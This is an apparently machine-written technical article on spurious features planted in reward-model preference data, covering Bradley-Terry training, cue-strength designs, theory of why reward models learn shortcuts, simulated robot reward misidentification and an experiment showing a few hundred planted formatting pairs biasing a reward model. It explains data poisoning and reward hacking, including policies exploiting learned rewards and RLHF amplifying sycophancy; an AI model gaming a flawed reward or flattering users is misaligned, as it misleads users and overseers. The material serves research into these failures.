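# Spurious Features Planted in Reward-Model Training Data and How They Are Exploited

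## How preference data trains a reward model, and what planting a feature means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Chatbot developers train reward models on human judgements and then use the scores to train the chatbot, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements are usually comparisons in which a person, or an AI system standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model can learn from these comparisons what makes an answer good, but it can also learn to reward other features the preferred answers tend to share, such as greater length, bold type or agreement with the user. The chatbot then learns to produce those features because they raise its score.

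Some researchers study this failure by producing it on purpose. They add a superficial feature, such as a stock phrase, to a set of comparisons so that it appears more often in the preferred answers. They train a reward model on the altered data and measure how much the phrase affects its scores. Then they train a language model to get high scores from that reward model and count how often the phrase appears in its answers.

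### The Bradley-Terry model

The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, the answer a judge chose and the answer the judge rejected. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course on RLHF, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer explains Rayleigh scattering, and the rejected one is a vague remark about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the label records only which answer the judge liked better, so both answers may be right or both wrong.

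Most reward models turn such labels into scores with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

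Training adjusts the network until the choices in the data become as probable as possible under this formula. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls towards zero as the chosen answer's lead grows, and rises roughly in line with the deficit when the chosen answer falls behind. Each pair's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(lead), so pairs that the model gets wrong affect training most, and pairs that it confidently gets right have almost no effect. The loss doesn't depend on why an answer was chosen, so the model can lower it by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers.

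The network is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A pairwise variant reads both answers together and returns the probability that the first is preferred. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the pairwise form because it performs better.

### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model whose answers the reward model scores. The simplest way to get higher-scoring answers is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy itself. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Developers can also train the policy on these top-scoring answers, a method known as rejection sampling.

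The other two common methods change the policy's weights, and both pursue the same goal:

maximise (average score of the policy's answers) − β × KL(policy, starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange text that happens to score well, or lose abilities it had before.

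Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works towards this goal by trial and error. The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the answers that scored better than expected more probable, while limiting how much each update changes the policy. The updated policy then writes the next batch.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without trial and error. The goal above has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each answer is its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Any policy therefore implies a reward, β × log(new probability / old probability). DPO puts that reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on preference pairs, either the original human ones or pairs labelled by a reward model. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, had the starting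 model write five answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and the worst. They did this once over all prompts (offline DPO) and also in rounds, with fresh answers from the updated policy each time (online DPO). PPO is always online. In online training, the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the policy changes, so a flaw in its scores has more chances to influence the policy.

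The exact solution also shows how a small flaw can become a large change in behaviour. Suppose the reward model adds 1.39 points to the score of any answer that contains a certain phrase. The odds that the policy uses the phrase then rise by a factor of e^(1.39/β), which is 4 when β is 1 and about a million when β is 0.1, the value in Zhang and colleagues' DPO runs. Real training stops well short of the exact solution, but it moves in that direction.

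### Spurious features and planted features

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, divide the properties of an answer into causal features, which determine how good it is, and spurious features, which merely correlate with the labels in the training data. By their criterion, people's preferences should stay the same if a spurious feature changes and the causal ones are held fixed. They acknowledge that this definition is partly normative, since annotators may well be swayed by a spurious feature, and calling it spurious expresses the view that it should not steer the policy. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses the word "shortcut" for much the same thing and lists verbosity and an agreeable tone among its examples.

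In ordinary preference data, it is hard to tell spurious features from real quality. Zhang and colleagues counted words in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public judge anonymous chatbots against each other. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. People may like length for its own sake, or the longer answers may have been more helpful. Liu and colleagues prove that the labels cannot always settle such a question. If a superficial feature and real quality are perfectly correlated, a judge who cares only about quality and a judge who also cares about the feature produce the same labels with the same probabilities, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Real correlations are weaker, so statistically controlling for length or format helps somewhat, but this works only for features that someone has thought to measure.

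A planted feature is a spurious feature that experimenters have linked to the label themselves, at a strength they know. They can insert the feature into already labelled pairs according to the label, in which case it cannot have caused the original judgement. Alternatively, as Zhang and colleagues did, they can make pairs of answers that are identical except for the feature and mark the one that has it as chosen, which makes the feature the label's only cause. Either way, the experimenters know the true cause of the label, can vary the strength of the link, and can train a second reward model on the same data without the insertion for comparison. Moya and colleagues describe this kind of control as "generally unavailable in real preference data". However, the experiments are less realistic because a planted feature such as a fixed opening phrase is a much cruder signal than tone or length.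 They show what a reward model will learn under known conditions but give little indication of how often this happens in practice.

Reliance is the change in a reward model's score when the feature changes and nothing else does. For a planted phrase, it is the score of an answer with the phrase minus the score of the same answer without it. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), following earlier work on causality, uses the term counterfactual invariance for zero reliance across every answer and every value of the feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) averages the squared score differences to get one figure for a whole model, so that a bonus on one answer and a penalty on another do not cancel out. Exploitation occurs when the policy shows the feature more often because the reward model gives answers with it higher scores. Reliance can exist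 without exploitation, for instance when the policy never produces the feature.

### What the experimenter has to choose

The planted feature may be a phrase such as "Sure, here is the response:", a format such as bold type, a property of the whole answer such as length, or, in a made-up task about choosing hotels, the size of the lobby.

Cue strength is calculated from the pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature. If q is the share of those pairs in which the answer with the feature is the chosen one, cue strength is the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). It is 0 when q is 50%, 1.39 when q is 80%, and 4.6 when q is 99%. Log-odds are used because, if the feature were a Bradley-Terry reward model's only input, the model's loss would be lowest when σ(bonus) equals q, so the best bonus for the feature would equal the cue strength. A real reward model's input includes the rest of the answer, so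 the bonus it learns may be larger or smaller.

Coverage is the share of all training pairs in which exactly one answer has the feature. The reward model learns nothing about the feature from a pair in which both answers have it, since a bonus on both sides leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. Coverage can therefore be smaller than the share of the data that the experimenters altered. That share varies widely: some experimenters rewrite most of the training set, while Zhang and colleagues, in several runs, added pairs amounting to less than 1% of theirs.

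The last choice is the starting policy. PPO can reinforce only what the policy sometimes writes, so a phrase that never occurs is never rewarded. Wang and colleagues started from a policy that already tended to use the planted phrase, because it had learned from the chosen answers. Zhang and colleagues ran some tests on a model that already favoured bold type and lists and others on a model with much milder habits. Liu and colleagues avoided the issue by adding the phrase by hand to a fixed share of the policy's samples before best-of-n selection. If a policy already shows the feature nearly 100% of the time, the rate has little room to rise. An experiment on that policy can show whether training keeps or removes the habit, but not whether exploitation would develop in a policy that started without it.

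### Three designs behind similar percentages

Published descriptions usually give the probability of inserting the phrase into chosen and into rejected answers, and these figures can mislead. Consider three designs.

(a) Exactly one answer in every pair has the phrase, and it is the chosen one 80% of the time.

(b) The experimenter adds the phrase to 80% of chosen answers and to 20% of rejected answers, independently.

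(c) The experimenter adds the phrase to 10% of chosen answers and never to a rejected one.

Assume that the phrase does not occur in the original answers. The arithmetic then runs as follows.

| | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen answer has the phrase | 80% | 64% | 10% |
| Only the rejected answer has it | 20% | 4% | 0% |
| Both have it | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Neither has it | 0% | 16% | 90% |
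| Coverage | 100% | 68% | 10% |
| Share of pairs altered | 100% | 84% | 10% |
| Cue strength | ln 4 = 1.39 | ln 16 = 2.77 | no finite value |
| Accuracy from the phrase alone | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Lowest average loss from the phrase alone | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

Papers can describe both design (a) and design (b) as "80% and 20%". In either design, a judge who picked the answer with the phrase, and tossed a coin when both answers or neither had it, would be right 80% of the time. But the cue in (b) is twice as strong in log-odds. When only one answer contains the phrase, the odds that it is the chosen answer are 4 to 1 in (a) and 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1, in (b). The odds are higher in (b) because the phrase misleads only when it is both missing from the chosen answer and present in the rejected one, and each of these is unlikely. Counterexamples make up one training pair in five in (a) and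 one in 25 in (b).

In design (c), the phrase always marks the preferred response. A larger bonus always lowers the loss on pairs that contain the phrase, so no finite bonus is best. The bonus stops growing because training ends and because the gradient shrinks on pairs the model already gets right. But only one pair in ten contains the phrase. The bottom row of the table combines strength and coverage. A reward model that scores both responses equally has an average loss of 0.69. Subtracting the figure in the row from 0.69 gives the most that the phrase alone can reduce the loss, which is 0.19 in (a), 0.32 in (b) and 0.07 in (c).

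Wang and colleagues' description of their experiment fits (a) better than (b). Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used (b) in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, and Liu and colleagues used (c).

### Measuring the outcome

The most direct test of a reward model uses matched pairs. Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a pattern such as bold type, removed the pattern, and compared the two versions with each reward model. They used 200 pairs per pattern and counted a tie as half a win. A model with no preference should give the version with the pattern a win rate of about 50%, though with 200 pairs, chance alone can move the result by some seven percentage points either way. The win rate also shows only the direction of a preference. A reward model that gave every bold answer an extra hundredth of a point would reach 100%, although so small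 a bonus would rarely outweigh a real difference in quality. Reliance is the size of the score difference, which the win rate does not measure.

A reversed-cue test shows whether the feature can outweigh answer quality in the reward model's rankings. The experimenter takes test pairs with trustworthy labels, moves the feature to the worse answers, and measures how often the reward model still ranks the better answer higher. Moya and colleagues also report the difference between the model's accuracy when the better answers have the feature and its accuracy when the worse ones do. This gap is zero for a model that ignores the feature and 100 percentage points for a model that relies only on it.

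Yang and colleagues chose a gentler version, in which the phrase appears on 30% of better answers and, independently, on 30% of worse ones, so it is uninformative but not systematically misleading. Only the worse answer has the phrase in 21% of pairs, and only the better answer has it in another 21%. In the remaining 58%, both have it or neither does. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of ordinary pairs and always prefers the answer with the phrase when only one has it. It would score about 62% on this test, a loss of 8 points, whereas a full reversal would take its score to zero. A model can therefore rely heavily on the phrase and still show only a small drop on the gentler test.

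The natural measure for the policy is how often its answers show the feature, compared with the rate before optimisation and the rate after optimising against a reward model trained without the planted data. For best-of-n, one can calculate the limits. In one of Liu and colleagues' settings, 5% of the samples carried the phrase. If the phrase had no effect on the reward model's scores, about 5% of the selected answers would contain it. If the reward model always ranked answers with the phrase first, the figure would rise to 34% with 8 samples and 96% with 64, the chances that at least one sample in the set contains it.

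Trained policies have no such ceiling, and how the results are counted matters more. Zhang and colleagues generated one answer to each prompt in a standard test set and reported the share of answers with bold type or lists. Wang and colleagues generated 50 answers to each prompt and reported the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This standard is so strict that if each answer independently had a 98% chance of containing the phrase, only 36% of prompts would meet it.

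## Theory and small-scale tests: why a reward model learns a planted feature

Using a planted feature lowers a reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, but the model's input also contains the rest of the answer, including what makes it good. It is less obvious why the model would keep using the feature after training on enough pairs to recognize quality. Several groups have studied this question with simplified mathematics and with problems small enough that the experimenters know the right answer.

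### Labels that fit two explanations

Liu and colleagues draw the problem as a causal graph. A prompt and two answers determine S, the amount by which the first answer serves the prompt better than the second. The two answers alone determine A, the difference between them in some artifact such as length or formatting. The judge's label depends on S, and the question is whether it also depends on A. The previous section gave the result of their Proposition 3.1, that the labels cannot always settle this. The proof is a single example. Suppose the judge picks the first answer with probability

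σ(b·S + a·A + c).

A judge who ignores the artifact has a = 0. Now let the artifact track quality perfectly, so that A = k·S + m. Then

b·S + c = (b − k)·S + A + (c − m).

The right-hand side describes a judge who gives the artifact a weight of 1. For example, when k = 1, m = 0 and b = 2, three judges pick each answer with the same probability on every pair: one who cares only about quality (2S), one who cares equally about quality and length (S + A), and one who cares only about length (2A).

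The proposition implies much less when the correlation is imperfect. In some pairs the artifact is then in the worse answer, and those pairs carry information about what the judge wants. If a model measures S and A exactly and the judge follows the formula, logistic regression recovers both weights as the data grow. A strong correlation only increases the number of pairs needed. The variance of the estimated artifact weight grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so matching the precision of the uncorrelated case takes about 1.3 times as many pairs at ρ = 0.5, five times as many at 0.9 and fifty times as many at 0.99. The proposition therefore proves that a reward model can be unable to find the right answer, but it doesn't establish how often this happens with ordinary data.

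When an experimenter inserts a phrase according to the label, the ambiguity does not need a perfect correlation. In the causal graph, the artifact is part of the answers before the judge reads them, whereas here the label decides where the phrase goes. For example, if answer A leads by one point, the judge picks it 73% of the time. If the experimenter then puts the phrase into the chosen answer with probability 80% and into the rejected one otherwise, as in design (a) of the previous section, A is the chosen answer in 92% of the pairs where A has the phrase and in 40% of those where B has it. A judge who gave the phrase a bonus of 1.39 points would produce the same figures, since σ(1 + 1.39) is 92% and σ(1 − 1.39) is 40%.

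By Bayes' rule, the same holds for every pair, regardless of the gap in quality, because the position of the phrase always multiplies the odds by four. So the loss is lowest when the bonus equals the cue strength, even for a model that scores the rest of the answer perfectly. A real network may miss that value if training stops early or if it cannot fit the rest of the pattern well. But relying on such a phrase is an error only by the standard of the people who planted it, since the phrase does help predict the labels in the training data.

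### Mean difference and leakage

Length, tone and similar features are already in the answers when the judge reads them, so the argument about inserted features does not cover them. Moya and colleagues analyse this more natural case. Their model describes each answer with a fixed list of numbers, some for spurious features and the rest for causal, or core, features. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers. They derive their results for DPO and show that training a linear reward model, the case used here, is equivalent to DPO with β equal to 1 and all weights starting at zero.

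For each pair, take the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. As the previous section explained, the loss scales each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(lead). When leads are small, this is close to 1/2 − lead/4, a straight line, and the weights at which the average gradient vanishes then have an exact formula. With one core and one spurious feature, the weight on the spurious one is

w_s = 2 (v_c·m_s − k·m_c) / (v_c·v_s − k²).

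Here m_c and m_s are the average differences in the core and the spurious feature, v_c and v_s are the average squared differences, and k is the average product of the two differences. Two terms in the formula can make w_s nonzero.

One of them contains m_s, the mean difference. For the phrase in design (a), the difference is +1 in 80% of pairs and −1 in the rest, so m_s is 0.6 and v_s is 1. If the phrase has no connection with the core feature (k = 0), w_s is 1.2. The exact answer is the cue strength, 1.39. The approximation is lower because it replaces the logistic curve with a straight line.

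A mean difference also acts from the start of training. All leads are zero at that point, so the first gradient step moves the spurious weight in proportion to m_s. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, encountered this effect in data with no planted features. They trained a language model to recall facts from a set of documents, using a reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of their pairs, the rejected answer was factually correct and differed from the chosen one only in features such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO lowered the probability of those correct answers along with the wrong ones, and accuracy did not improve.

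The other term, k·m_c, which Moya and colleagues call correlation leakage, can operate even when the mean difference is zero. Suppose that in half the pairs the chosen answer is clearly better (a core difference of 1) and also longer (a length difference of 1). In the other half, the two answers are equally good and the chosen one is shorter (a length difference of −1). Chosen and rejected answers then have the same average length, so comparing averages would not reveal a problem. But m_c, v_c and k are all 0.5 and v_s is 1, which gives a weight of 4 on quality and −2 on length. The reward model penalises long answers, although length correlates with quality in these data. The straight line is not accurate for leads of this size, but an exact fit would also penalise length, because only a negative weight on length can explain why the shorter answer is chosen when quality is equal.

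### When the two effects cancel

Moya and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 states that if the mean difference or the correlation is nonzero, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero. "Generically" excludes cases where v_c·m_s equals k·m_c and the two terms cancel. Such cases are vanishingly rare among all possible sets of averages, but the averages in a preference dataset come from a judge's decisions, and a very common assumption about judges produces exactly this cancellation.

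Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a weight of 0.4 on quality and none on length, and the differences in quality and length between the two answers each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The chosen answers will then lead by about 0.2 in quality and, because longer answers tend to be better, by about 0.1 in length. Both of the theorem's conditions hold, and the theorem's formula gives a weight on length of 2 × (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.75, which is zero. In general, when a judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the model sees everything the judge responds to, the loss is lowest at the judge's own weights. In their plain-language account, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, Moya and colleagues write that ordinary preference training will put weight on how good an answer looks even when the labels match actual goodness perfectly,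 but whether it does depends on more than the correlation between looking good and being good.

The cancellation fails if the reward model measures quality imperfectly. Suppose the judge stays the same, but the reward model reads each difference in quality with a random error as large as the typical difference. This doubles v_c to 2 and leaves the other averages unchanged. The weight on quality falls to 0.17, and the weight on length rises from zero to 0.11, about two thirds of the weight on quality. Length now provides information about the part of quality that the model misreads, so using it improves the predictions. This is probably the usual situation for real reward models, which can detect an answer's length or format far more reliably than its truth. A judge who is swayed by length has a similar effect, because the labels then depend on length.

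### Why more pairs do not help

The quantities in the formula are averages over the source of the data, so collecting more pairs from that source makes the estimates more precise but does not change the quantities. In the phrase example, the estimated bonus would be 1.39 whether the model was fitted to 100 pairs or 10,000, but the standard error would fall from 0.25 to 0.025.

Theorem 5.3 bounds a trained model's loss on new data by the sum of an estimation error and a shift error. The estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs, while the shift error does not depend on the number of pairs. The shift error does harm only if the feature's relation to quality changes. While the phrase keeps marking the better answer 80% of the time, relying on it lowers the average loss to 0.50, from 0.69 for a model that gives all answers equal scores.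 If the phrase instead marks the worse answer 80% of the time, the same bonus raises the loss to 1.33.

These results assume that the features are fixed in advance, that they divide cleanly into core and spurious, and that the score is linear in them, whereas a neural network builds its own features during training. They also assume that leads are small, because they approximate the logistic curve with a straight line. The line differs from the curve by less than 0.02 for leads up to one point and by up to 0.12 for leads of two points. Planted cues are often stronger than that. For example, a phrase that marks the chosen answer 99% of the time requires a bonus of 4.6. For such cues, the formula can indicate whether the model will rely on the phrase and in which direction, but not how much.

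### Tests with a known answer

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on linear models with five core and five spurious features. In one set of runs, they sampled feature differences directly from a distribution with a nonzero mean and trained for 15,000 steps on 10,000 pairs, repeating each run 30 times. The spurious weights settled close to the value the formula predicted. When the simulated judge's labels also depended on the spurious features, the reward differences grew too large for the linear approximation, and the researchers had to correct for the curve's flattening to get the right size for the weights.

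In the most informative runs, the judge used only the core features. The spurious weights first rose past the predicted value, then drifted down, but were still above it when training ended. The cancellation argument explains this path. The mean difference in the spurious features pulls their weights up from the first step, and the pull reverses only after the weights on the core features have grown. A reward model whose training stops early can therefore keep a reliance on spurious features that longer training would have removed.

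Another test varied the number of training pairs from 200 to 50,000, with a correlation of 0.75 between core and spurious features. As the number of pairs grew, accuracy on data like the training set rose slightly, but accuracy on data with the sign of the spurious features flipped stayed just below the 50% expected by chance. Here too the labels depended only on the core features, so a model with no limit on its weights should have learned to ignore the spurious ones. One possible reason this model did not is that the experimenters limited the total size of its weights. Under such a limit, a model can lower its loss by spreading weight over correlated features.

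They also trained a small linear reward model on comparisons among five items. The spurious feature and one core feature always appeared together, in the same two items, which makes this a small example of Liu and colleagues' perfect correlation. The true weights were 0.1 on the core feature and zero on the spurious one, but the comparisons determine only the sum of the two weights. Gradient descent starting from zero updates both weights equally, so it would give each 0.05. As expected, the learned spurious weight was not zero, and more comparisons did not reduce it.

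For neural networks, Moya and colleagues gave every simulated answer a hidden quality and generated ten core features from it, each with random noise of size 1.0. They added ten spurious features that correlated with quality and a single shortcut feature with noise of only 0.15. A fixed random network then mixed all the features so that the trained model could not tell which input was which. In a reversed-cue test, the model's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with quality than on pairs where they conflicted. The shortcut was a much cleaner measure of quality than any single core feature, so the best possible fit to the training data had to use it. Under these conditions, reliance on the shortcut persists even with unlimited data, but it would be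 weaker if the shortcut were no more reliable than the evidence it competes with.

The last test used a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a made-up task of choosing the better of two hotels for a traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Street number, floor, building age, renovation year, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees did not, but in the training data they had a correlation of 0.99 with quality. After DPO on 5,000 pairs, the model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the experimenters removed the correlation and 64% when they reversed it. A model that used only the spurious details would have scored close to zero on the reversed test, so the core features still decided most choices. Because a correlation of 0.99 makes the two kinds of feature very hard to separate, the test is weak evidence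 about the looser correlations in ordinary preference data. Adding ties, which a later section examines, considerably raised accuracy on the reversed test.

### How a policy turns reliance into exploitation

So far the planted feature has affected only scores. The previous section stated, without deriving it, which policy best balances the average score against the KL penalty. The derivation is short. Giving slightly more probability to an answer y earns r(y) and costs β × (ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1), where π₀ is the starting policy and π the trained one. At the optimum this net gain must be equal for all answers, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the total. So r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same constant for every answer, and therefore

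π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

Now suppose that the reward model adds a bonus b to any answer containing a certain phrase, and that answers with and without the phrase are otherwise equally good. Adding up the probabilities on each side gives the new frequency f in terms of the old frequency f₀:

f/(1 − f) = f₀/(1 − f₀) × e^(b/β).

If the starting policy uses a phrase 5% of the time, the odds of the phrase appearing are 1 to 19. With the bonus of ln 4 from design (a) and β = 1, the odds become 4 to 19, a frequency of 17%. With β = 0.5 they become 16 to 19, or 46%. With β = 0.1 practically every answer contains the phrase. The table repeats the calculation for other starting frequencies.

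| Frequency before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% | over 99.99% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

The KL penalty explains the jump. A policy that goes from using the phrase 5% of the time to always using it, and changes nothing else, has a KL divergence of ln 20, about 3.0. It gains 95% of 1.39, or 1.32, in reward. At β = 1 the penalty is 3.0, which is more than the gain, so the best policy uses the phrase only 17% of the time. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and the best policy uses it almost always. The reward model and its reliance on the phrase are identical in both cases.

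Only the ratio of b to β appears in the formula, so the scale of the scores matters as much as the penalty. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, and that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still lead to different policies. Designs (a) and (b) give another example. If each reward model learned a bonus equal to its cue strength, the policy at β = 1 would use the phrase 17% of the time after (a) and 46% after (b).

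The calculation describes the optimum and assumes that the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the score. If answers with the phrase tend to be worse in other ways, their lower scores partly offset the bonus. Always returning the highest-scoring answer corresponds to a β close to zero and removes any gradual trade-off. Moya and colleagues note that even a small spurious weight can then change which answer is chosen when the best answers are close in quality.

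### When training amplifies agreement

Unlike a stock phrase, agreement with the user already appears in a sizeable share of almost every starting policy's answers, so training has plenty to amplify. Earlier work had mainly measured that preference optimisation increases agreement, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) characterises theoretically when it does. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), crediting Shapira and colleagues, summarises the condition: agreement is amplified when endorsing the user's view is already correlated with high reward among the starting policy's answers.

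The reweighting formula leads to the same kind of condition. Under very light optimisation, agreement increases if the starting policy's agreeing answers score higher on average than its other answers. Under stronger optimisation, agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average of e^(r/β), which gives more influence to the highest scores, so the outcome can reverse. For example, if 40% of answers agree with the user, nine in ten of these might score 0 and one in ten score 3, an average of 0.3, while every disagreeing answer scores 0.5. At β = 10, training lowers the share of agreeing answers slightly, to 39.6%. At β = 1, it raises the share to 54%, because the few agreeing answers that score 3 get much more weight. Comparing average scores would predict a decline in both cases.

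*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* concludes more broadly that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because comparisons between answers lose too much of what the judge values. That holds for more data of the same kind if judges reward agreement or if the reward model cannot detect correctness well. It does not hold for all comparisons, because pairs in which the chosen answer corrects the user, or in which both answers agree with the user equally, carry information that separates agreement from quality.

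### A test in simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the earliest systematic experiment on these questions, which used three simulated control tasks rather than language. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The experimenters wrote the reward function for each task, so they could generate correct preferences between pairs of recorded movements and later score any policy by the true reward.

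The reward models were first given favourable conditions, with 52,326 distinct comparisons and inputs that included everything needed to work out the true reward. One policy was then trained on the learned reward and another on the true one, each for a million iterations, and the results were averaged over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
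|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the good one, so a failure of the reinforcement learning stage cannot explain the gap. In Reacher, the bad policy earned 45.0 points from the learned reward and the good one earned 3.4. Too little data or too small a network cannot easily explain the gap either, because the reward models were about as accurate on new pairs as on their training pairs.

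The reward models closely matched the true reward on the recorded movements but differed greatly from it elsewhere. In Feeding, the spoon approached from in front of the face in nearly all the recordings, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth predicted the reward as well as the distance did. The reward model used the signed difference, so the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In Reacher, the model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but gave its highest scores to an arm that was folded and spinning fast.

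Tien and colleagues traced the Reacher failure to what they call distractor features. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort of moving, but the input also contained the angles and speeds of the arm's joints. Removing all of these greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. The distractors also made the trained policy's movements differ much more from those in the training data. These features were part of the simulation, and the experimenters did not set how strongly each one predicted the labels, so the experiment shows the effect of having a spurious feature available but not of a cue of known strength.

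Removing the distractors also slightly improved the reward model's accuracy on new pairs, so the recordings held some evidence against them. Across the experiments, accuracy predicted policy quality poorly. Some reward models with over 99% accuracy produced bad policies, and sometimes a change that raised accuracy made the policy worse. Errors in the preference labels added to the problem, as did hiding some of the causal features from the reward model. Hiding features has the same effect as observing quality imperfectly in the linear calculation above.

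Tien and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons that cover more of the possible behaviour and requesting new ones during training. Comparing a spoon behind the patient's head with a spoon at the mouth would have contradicted the signed difference at once, but the original recordings contained few or no movements behind the head.

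## Words and formatting inserted into real preference data

Unlike Tien and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues controlled the strength of their spurious features. They planted bold type and lists in a large set of real chatbot comparisons and traced the effect from the training pairs through the reward model to the policy. Their preprint appeared in September 2024, and the version in the 2025 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics added PPO runs and tests of ways to remove the bias.

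### Building the biased pairs

The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each from different language models. GPT-4 had scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average score in each comparison was labeled as preferred. Formatting already predicts these labels slightly. In one standard version of the data, lists appear in 34.5% of preferred answers and 27.9% of the others, and bold type appears in 3.2% of preferred answers and 2.6% of the others.

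Zhang and colleagues removed this cue from their base dataset by deleting the pairs that contained formatting. They give the dataset's size as 71.6K pairs, but their two accounts of the selection differ. In the preprint, they drew two pairs per prompt at random and deleted any pair in which either answer had a pattern, which left 71.6K. In the 2025 text, they reach the same figure by keeping pairs whose scores differ by more than 1.0, and they mention the deletion only alongside the results. On the preprint's account, 0.70% of the base dataset is about 500 pairs. If 71.6K counts the pairs before the deletion, 0.70% of the base dataset would be fewer than half as many.

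The researchers built the biased pairs from answers that seven open models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and ChatGLM families gave to Chatbot Arena prompts. They kept the answers that contained bold type or a list and made a copy of each with the formatting removed. They always labelled the formatted version as chosen, so the cue strength has no finite value. Because the base dataset contains no formatting, coverage equals the share of planted pairs, which is at most 1.4% for any one pattern.

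The reward model started from Llama-3-8B-it, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. It made one pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs. When planted pairs made up 0.70% of the data, the average batch held slightly less than one, and at 0.14% about five in six batches held none. At 0.70%, planted pairs can lower the average loss by at most 0.005 from its starting value of 0.69, so a developer watching the training curve would not notice them.

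### The response to each dose

The table gives the matched-pair win rates, with 200 test pairs per pattern.

| Planted pairs added | Approximate number | Win rate of bold | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |
| 0.70% bold and 1.40% lists | 1,500 | 83.0% | 80.0% |

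The bold and list columns come from separate reward models, except in the first and last rows. For the last row, the researchers planted twice as many list pairs as bold pairs, because the preference for bold tended to dominate when the numbers were equal.

A hundred list pairs moved the list win rate by 20 points, and a thousand moved it by only eight more. The bold win rate hardly moved at first, then jumped between 250 and 500 pairs. The step from 57.5% to 61% is within the seven points or so that chance can produce. Zhang and colleagues report a single figure for each dose, without repeated training runs, so the exact location of the jump is uncertain. For both patterns, the overall effect is much larger than the noise.

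The Bradley-Terry loss explains much of why so few planted pairs can affect the reward model among more than 70,000. In an ordinary pair, the chosen answer differs from the rejected one in many ways, and the model can lower its loss by using any of them. In a planted pair, formatting is the only difference, so the whole gradient from that pair goes into the bonus for formatting. The other 99% of the data don't counteract this, because neither answer in those pairs has bold type or a list. The absolute number of planted pairs therefore probably matters more than their share of the data.

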